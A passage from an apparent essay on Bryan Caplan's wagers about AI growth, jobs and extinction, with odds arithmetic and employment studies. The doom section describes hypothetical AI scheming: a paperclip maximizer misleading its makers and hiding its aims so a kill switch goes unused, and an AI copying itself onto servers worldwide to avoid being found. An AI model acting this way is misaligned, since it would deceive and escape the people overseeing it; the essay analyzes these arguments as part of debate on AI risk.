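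| Other side's stake | $500 of stock | $1,000 | $60,000 |
| Break-even probability | 20% | 17% | 20% |

The Moll bet has the same four-to-one odds as Caplan's bet with Barnett. It requires half as much growth, in one country, but allows only about seven years instead of nearly twenty. Under its terms, only humans count as people, in case official statistics someday include AI systems in the population. In *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the Marginal Revolution blogger called the disagreement genuine and important and sided with Moll.

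A win for MacAskill would embarrass Caplan because it would be strong evidence against the claim that politics and other bottlenecks will keep growth close to normal. It would also come nine years before Caplan's own deadline. But it would not cost him any money, because the United States produces only about a quarter of world output at market prices, so 15% growth there would add only about four percentage points to world growth. Barnett would still need the boom to spread to other countries to win.

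### Jobs

Caplan seems to have written little about how AI will affect employment, and his long conversation with 80,000 Hours about AI didn't touch on unemployment. The closest he comes is in a suggested answer he posted to a question about Paul Krugman on his labor economics midterm, where he wrote that productivity growth cuts jobs in one sector, other sectors expand, and living standards rise. Because the question was about Krugman and he wrote the exam before GPT-4 existed, the answer is a guide to how he thinks about technology in general, not a forecast about AI.

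In a hypothetical village of 100 workers, 60 bake bread and 40 cut hair. Each baker makes 10 loaves a day, so the village eats 600. A new oven then doubles each baker's output. If the villagers still want 600 loaves, 30 bakers are enough, and the other 30 need other work. Because bread is cheaper, people have money left over for haircuts, and the former bakers become hairdressers. The village ends up with as much bread as before, 75% more haircuts and the same number of jobs.

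Sometimes the improved industry also grows. The Hoover Institution gives the example of cotton textiles, where machines made cloth so cheap that sales rose sharply. Twenty-seven years later, the industry employed 320,000 people, far more than before.

Some libertarian conclusions follow fairly directly from the village example. If the bakers' guild got the oven banned, everyone would go without the extra haircuts. If hairdressers needed an expensive license, the former bakers might stay unemployed, for much the same reason that licensing raised mechanics' wages in Caplan's exam. Limits on building homes could also stop people from moving to places with new jobs.

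The village is richer, so its government could afford to support the bakers while they retrain. Whether it should depends on how well such programs work and what people owe each other, and we can't tell either from the example. Caplan told 80,000 Hours that governments should focus redistribution on people with the biggest problems instead of taking money from everyone to give to everyone. He was talking about welfare states in general, but his view would also count against a universal basic income as a response to AI.

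Caplan thinks bad rules will hold AI back, and he would like governments to repeal many of them. If they did, he would be more likely to lose his bet with Barnett on growth. He subtitled his post on the bet "I really hope I lose!"

Education is the part of the labor market Caplan knows best. He discussed it with Ariel Krakowski in an interview dated March 16, 2026 (Cato Institute, *Bryan Caplan discusses how AI changes higher education on the Zappable podcast*, 2026), which he shared on *Bet On It* on April 13 (Caplan, 2026). His earlier book implies that if a degree mainly certifies intelligence and diligence, AI could make much of what students learn obsolete without reducing demand for degrees, as long as employers still wanted the certificate. Cheating is a bigger threat on this theory, because a grade earned with a chatbot certifies very little. Colleges could respond with more supervised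 exams.

### If AI can do every job

The obvious objection to the village example is that AI might learn to cut hair as well. Earlier machines replaced workers at particular tasks, leaving plenty of other tasks for people to do. An AI that could do nearly all of them would leave displaced workers with no better work to move to.

People might still have jobs, but those jobs could pay very little. If a machine can do a hairdresser's daily work for $10 and anyone can buy another machine, customers who don't care who cuts their hair won't pay a person more than $10 for the same work. But some customers do care who serves them. The Hoover Institution also cites the economist Alex Imas, who notes that Starbucks has pulled back from automation because people missed the personal touch. This preference may protect baristas and hairdressers better than accountants, whose clients mostly want correct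 accounts.

The objection depends on the same assumption as Barnett's growth argument, that AI workers are cheap to copy and can replace people almost everywhere. Caplan can therefore answer both by pointing to bottlenecks. If the economy still needs people to run things, sign off on decisions and do physical work, growth will be slower and those people will remain valuable. He is likely to lose his bets if the bottlenecks disappear, and the reassuring story about bakers would then be much less reliable.

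Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. Labor market researchers mostly disagree with forecasts like this.

The 2026 employment studies don't show anything on that scale, though some show young workers losing ground. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that American employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no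 discernible drop in total headcount. In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). That suggests something other than AI, such as a weak economy, may explain part of the pattern elsewhere too.

So far this looks more like the village with its new oven than like Amodei's forecast, but it also shows that total employment can hold up while people at the start of their careers are hurt most. The village example leaves this out, and it doesn't guarantee that the new jobs will arrive quickly or go to the same people. The studies are a poor test of the objection that AI will replace labor everywhere, since they measure the effects of AI that still couldn't do most jobs from start to finish.

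## The end-of-the-world bets and Caplan's case against doom

Caplan's doubts about AI catastrophe predate all of his bets on what AI can do. In 2016 he challenged people who fear one possible disaster to explain why they don't fear the others. AI was one of his examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered with a chain of claims and asked which one Caplan denied. Caplan published the answer in full in *So Far* on March 29 and replied to each claim within about a day.

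### Which claim does he deny?

Yudkowsky started with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind can be highly intelligent and still pursue almost any goal. For example, a machine could be brilliant at planning and care only about making paperclips. Understanding human morality wouldn't by itself make it want to be moral. In his reply, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" and complained that the rest was jargon.

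Caplan's full reply to the next argument, instrumental convergence, was "Agree." The argument is that very different goals give a machine similar reasons to do harmful things. A machine built to make paperclips would have reason to use the atoms in your body even if it didn't hate you. It would also have reasons to gather resources, persuade its programmers that it was friendly, and hide its real aims until it was almost certain to win.

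Yudkowsky thought it quite plausible that AI would improve very rapidly, end up far more capable than people, or both, but Caplan disagreed, "at least in spirit." He thought his colleague Robin Hanson had won a debate with Yudkowsky about "foom," the idea that an AI able to improve itself would quickly surpass human intelligence. Caplan also wrote that he would be grateful for self-driving cars by the time his younger son could drive, ten years later. Driverless taxis reached several American cities within those ten years.

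Yudkowsky concluded that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. Caplan replied that no species is automatically nice, so this was a flimsy reason to worry. He thought it plausible that some AIs would be dangerous, but only because governments would make them that way on purpose. He found this no scarier than the dangerous governments that already exist. He thought a bigger role for AI might even help, given the human error and passion in nuclear politics.

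This is hard to reconcile with his agreement about paperclips. If almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons to grab resources and mislead its makers, people could build a dangerous AI without wanting to. One of Caplan's readers made this point, and another, a programmer, added that every large program has had bugs. He had fixed some that corrupted entire hard drives, but only because he could restart the machine and restore a backup. Yudkowsky asked whether Caplan thought a paperclip maximizer would be harmless, would never become much smarter than people, or would never exist unless a government wanted one. Caplan didn't answer in the comments.

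Caplan's best answer would have been that scheming machines will stay near human level, so the police could handle them as they handle clever criminals. Most of his case therefore depended on his disagreement about speed, and GPT-4's jump from a D to an A bears most directly on that disagreement. The jump was strong evidence that AI could improve much faster than he had assumed. It was weaker evidence for foom, in which an AI rapidly improves itself, because people at OpenAI built GPT-4, and we can't infer how long the improvement took from the three months between two product releases.

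A few weeks after the retest, Caplan told The Guardian that runaway self-improvement was still a "bizarre argument." He described it as the belief that an AI will reach infinite intelligence in an instant, and objected that nothing has ever been infinite. But Yudkowsky's claim requires only that an AI become much smarter than humans. Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees' forests without being infinitely smarter than chimpanzees.

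Yudkowsky also argued that a moderate effort might not be enough to make AI safe. Rocket parts are under far more stress than bridge parts, so a bridge builder's habits won't keep a rocket from exploding. Engineers can't repair a distant space probe if the fault is in the antenna that receives their instructions. Designers of secret codes have to assume that clever opponents will search for flaws. He thought superhuman AI would be difficult in all these ways at once, and that its developers were taking less care than bridge engineers. Caplan's reply didn't discuss these comparisons.

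Yudkowsky said AI frightened him more than other threats because he could see how it would cause a disaster. He argued that good trends usually continue, but that if telescopes showed an asteroid heading for Earth, nobody would expect centuries of rising living standards to deflect it. The comparison makes his argument look stronger than it is, because astronomers have a long record of predicting orbits and nobody has any record of predicting superhuman machines. He admitted that the mechanism wouldn't be as clear to other people.

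One reader gave each of the four claims a 50% chance, multiplied them to get about 6%, and concluded that there was probably nothing to worry about. But a 6% chance that everyone dies is enormous, and someone who rejects Yudkowsky's confidence still has to put the probability far below that before extinction stops being a serious concern.

### Control, base rates and germs

Caplan's fullest statement on AI risk since GPT-4 is in 80,000 Hours' *Bryan Caplan on why you should stop reading the news* (2023), the interview in which he also discussed growth. He called the risk of a terrible outcome "very low" but gave no probability of extinction, and he doesn't seem to have published one elsewhere. He gave "under 1%" as the chance that by 2060 there will be AIs with goals of their own that their makers can't edit. This figure is not an estimate of doom, because such AIs might be harmless and people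 could do great damage with AIs they control perfectly.

He put it so low because people want machines that do what they're told. He compared AI to dogs, which humans have changed enormously over thousands of years without breeding one that turns on its master. If a machine does misbehave, he expects its owners to have a kill switch. He told 80,000 Hours that he would worry quite a bit more about autonomous machines without one, though he still wouldn't lose sleep.

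A kill switch works only if someone knows when to use it. In 2016 Caplan agreed that a paperclip maximizer would conceal its aims until it was nearly sure of winning, which means its owners would see no reason to switch it off. Rob Wiblin raised a different problem, that an AI could copy itself onto servers around the world and be very hard to find. Caplan answered that defenders would have AI too, and he had no strong view about which side would have the advantage. When Wiblin asked him to imagine attackers having it for a decade, he agreed that this would be "a big deal" and probably involve starvation.

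His other main argument relies on a base rate. People have often predicted the end of humanity, and they have never been right. But nobody could observe a different rate, because a correct prediction would leave no one to record it. The argument also depends on which base rate is used. The blogger Scott Alexander, answering a similar argument from Tyler Cowen, wrote in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that major inventions have killed everyone about 0% of the time, while more intelligent successor species have wiped out their predecessors about 100% of the time.

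Caplan knew this objection and called it nihilistic. If no base rate is better than another, he said, we can't learn from experience at all. Wiblin suggested averaging over several plausible comparisons instead. That is reasonable, but it doesn't give Caplan a very low probability of extinction. If you are 95% confident that AI belongs with ordinary inventions and 5% confident that it belongs with successor species, the average is a 5% chance of extinction. To go much lower, Caplan needs a reason to think AI is nothing like a new species. His reason is that people will control it, so his base rate depends on the argument about control and adds little to it.

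Caplan is more persuasive about biological weapons. Wiblin worried that AI would help small groups design deadly viruses. Caplan asked how much danger AI would add to what people can already do, and pointed out that building a weapon takes labs and materials as well as ideas. Suppose a group rates 2 out of 10 for ideas and 3 for equipment, and its weakest input limits how far it gets. Perfect ideas would raise it only from 2 to 3. Caplan could imagine AI doubling the risk, but he considered the original risk too small for a doubling to matter much. Wiblin replied that a project that now takes 1,000 biologists might later take 100 and eventually fewer than ten, and that many countries have suitable labs. If equipment is that easy to find, ideas are the limiting input and Caplan's argument is much weaker.

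Caplan seems to have said little about pausing AI or regulating its safety. He told The Guardian that he was "excited, overall," and that all progress hurts someone, as vaccines hurt funeral homes. In the 80,000 Hours interview he complained that people respond to every disaster by demanding that it never happen again, though earthquake codes strict enough to prevent every collapse would make housing enormously expensive. This is a good argument about losses a society can survive and learn from, but it doesn't apply to extinction, which must not happen even once, unless the chance is so small that almost any precaution would be excessive.

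### The two bets

In January 2017, Caplan announced in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he had paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface, even if AI has killed 99% of them. He also wins if a person deliberately uses an AI to end the world. The bet may therefore exclude the danger he had found most plausible in 2016, a government building a hostile AI on purpose.

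Yudkowsky proposed the bet partly as a joke. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one on AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol and one on the presidential election, while Caplan kept winning. He wanted to use Caplan's luck to save the world. He warned in a comment on Caplan's Econlib announcement that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part."

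Caplan announced his second bet on April 21, 2026. He had paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, who will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on the same date in 2030. Caplan dismissed the idea of extinction with "Bah!", but he wrote that AI had advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected, so anyone who fears doom should think him even more likely to lose this bet than the first.

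Caplan linked that word to his essay "The Philosophy of Bah." He argues there that when an argument leads to an absurd conclusion, the conclusion is usually more obviously false than the premises are true, so you can reject the argument without finding the mistake. He puts AI annihilation in the same class as visits from aliens. His approach is sensible for a clever proof that you don't exist, but less reliable for machines smarter than people, because nobody has the experience that would make their behavior obvious.

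### What the bets tell us

Both bets have Caplan paying one dollar now for two later. If p is the probability of doom before 2030, r is the yearly rate at which he discounts future money (after inflation), and t is the number of years to run, the bet breaks even when

2 × (1 − p) / (1 + r)ᵗ = 1, so p = 1 − (1 + r)ᵗ / 2.

| Bet | Years to run | Break-even probability at 5% | Break-even probability at 3% |
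|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13 | 6% | 27% |
| Colbourn, 2026 | 3.7 | 40% | 44% |

At a 5% discount rate, taking the 2017 bet implies that Caplan put the chance of doom by 2030 below about 6%. The 2026 bet implies only that he puts it below 40%, so even someone who thought humanity had a one-in-three chance of dying out by 2030 could reasonably take his side. We learn less about Caplan's beliefs from the newer bet because its terms are better for him.

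Even these figures assume that Caplan would otherwise have spent the money. If he would have invested it, we learn nothing about p from the bet. At 5% a year, $100 grows to about $189 in 13 years, so the bet's $200 is better if the world survives. If the world ends, he would have lost the investment too. Caplan saw this and described the 2017 wager as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since mortgages would also go unpaid if the world ended.

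The risk of not being paid matters more. A reader, Ted Sanders, thought the main question was whether both men would remember to settle the bet in 2030. With a one-in-ten chance of default and a 5% discount rate, the 2017 bet loses Caplan money on average, even if doom is impossible.

Caplan will probably win both bets, but winning would be only weak evidence that he is right about doom. Someone who forecasts a 1% chance of doom by 2030 gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving until then, and someone who forecasts 30% gives it a 70% chance. Survival is therefore about 1.4 times as likely under the first forecast (0.99 / 0.70). If you had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right, survival would raise your probability for the lower one from 50% to about 59%.

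For anyone who expects doom later, survival to 2030 is even weaker evidence. When pressed in 2016 for a date, Yudkowsky said he seemed to be planning for a horizon of 8 to 40 years. Someone certain of doom who spread the probability evenly over that period would still have given humanity about a four-in-five chance of reaching 2030.

Yudkowsky made a better-designed bet in 2008. He took $10 from a reader and will repay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that doesn't share human values and the world survives it. Years without such an AI don't count for either side, so the bet tests whether it would kill us, regardless of when it arrives.

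### Should doomers be in debt?

Caplan ended his 2026 announcement by saying he had never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years. He thought doomers "obviously" would if they took their own view seriously.

Whether they should depends on how likely they think doom is. Suppose Carla has $100,000 to spend over the next four years and expects another $100,000 for the four after that. She can borrow now and repay 30% more in the second period, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that the world will end first. Each dollar she borrows costs her $1.30 with 70% probability, or 91 cents on average, so she gains 9 cents on average. But the more she borrows, the less an extra dollar is worth to her now and the more each dollar she repays will be worth to her later. If doubling her spending halves the value of an extra dollar to her, she should borrow only about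 $4,000. At a 50% chance of doom she should borrow about $18,000, and at 90% about $61,000.

So the argument works against people who are nearly certain that the end is close, but not against someone who thinks the risk is 10% or even 30%, which is more than enough to be very worried.

Colbourn fits that description fairly well, and he did borrow. Grilo (2024) reports in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that he gave €10,000 to PauseAI as part of a wager with Colbourn. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo €20,000, adjusted for inflation. For Colbourn, this amounts to a loan at about 21% a year above inflation. He had told Grilo that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, was zero to five years away and would carry about a 90% chance of doom.

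Several people told Colbourn that he had made a bad deal. Zach Stein-Perlman argued that he could have borrowed €10,000 elsewhere, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 four years later. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at around 10%, but the rate might rise and he could lose the collateral. He also had trouble guaranteeing payment on larger bets, and he had heard that a contract secured on his house probably wouldn't hold up. This supports the reply that lenders limit how much doomers can borrow, but the reply is incomplete because people can also spend savings or sell property. Colbourn said he would sell a rental house if he had to.

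The more sincerely someone expects the world to end, the riskier it is to lend to them. A doomer benefits from the loan only by spending the money, and may then be unable to repay it. Grilo allowed for this risk. He could have earned about 20% by investing his money until the bet came due, so Colbourn's promise to double it was worthwhile if Grilo expected to receive at least 60% of what he was owed.

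Money also becomes much less useful close to extinction, because there is little time left to spend it and nobody knows exactly when to start. Colbourn wanted the money for PauseAI, since he thought a sum donated in 2024 could do far more good than twice as much in 2028. He also wanted the publicity. He had hoped to bet against someone who favored faster AI development, and he offered to bet up to $250,000.

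Caplan is probably right that few doomers are borrowing to enjoy their final years, but he is wrong to treat this as evidence that they are insincere. People who think a disaster is likely and preventable have a better use for borrowed money, which is trying to prevent it. Colbourn, who took Caplan's bet, was already doing this. Fear of doom also wasn't his only reason to take the €10,000. He expected his investments to more than double by the time he had to repay, provided that people were still around.
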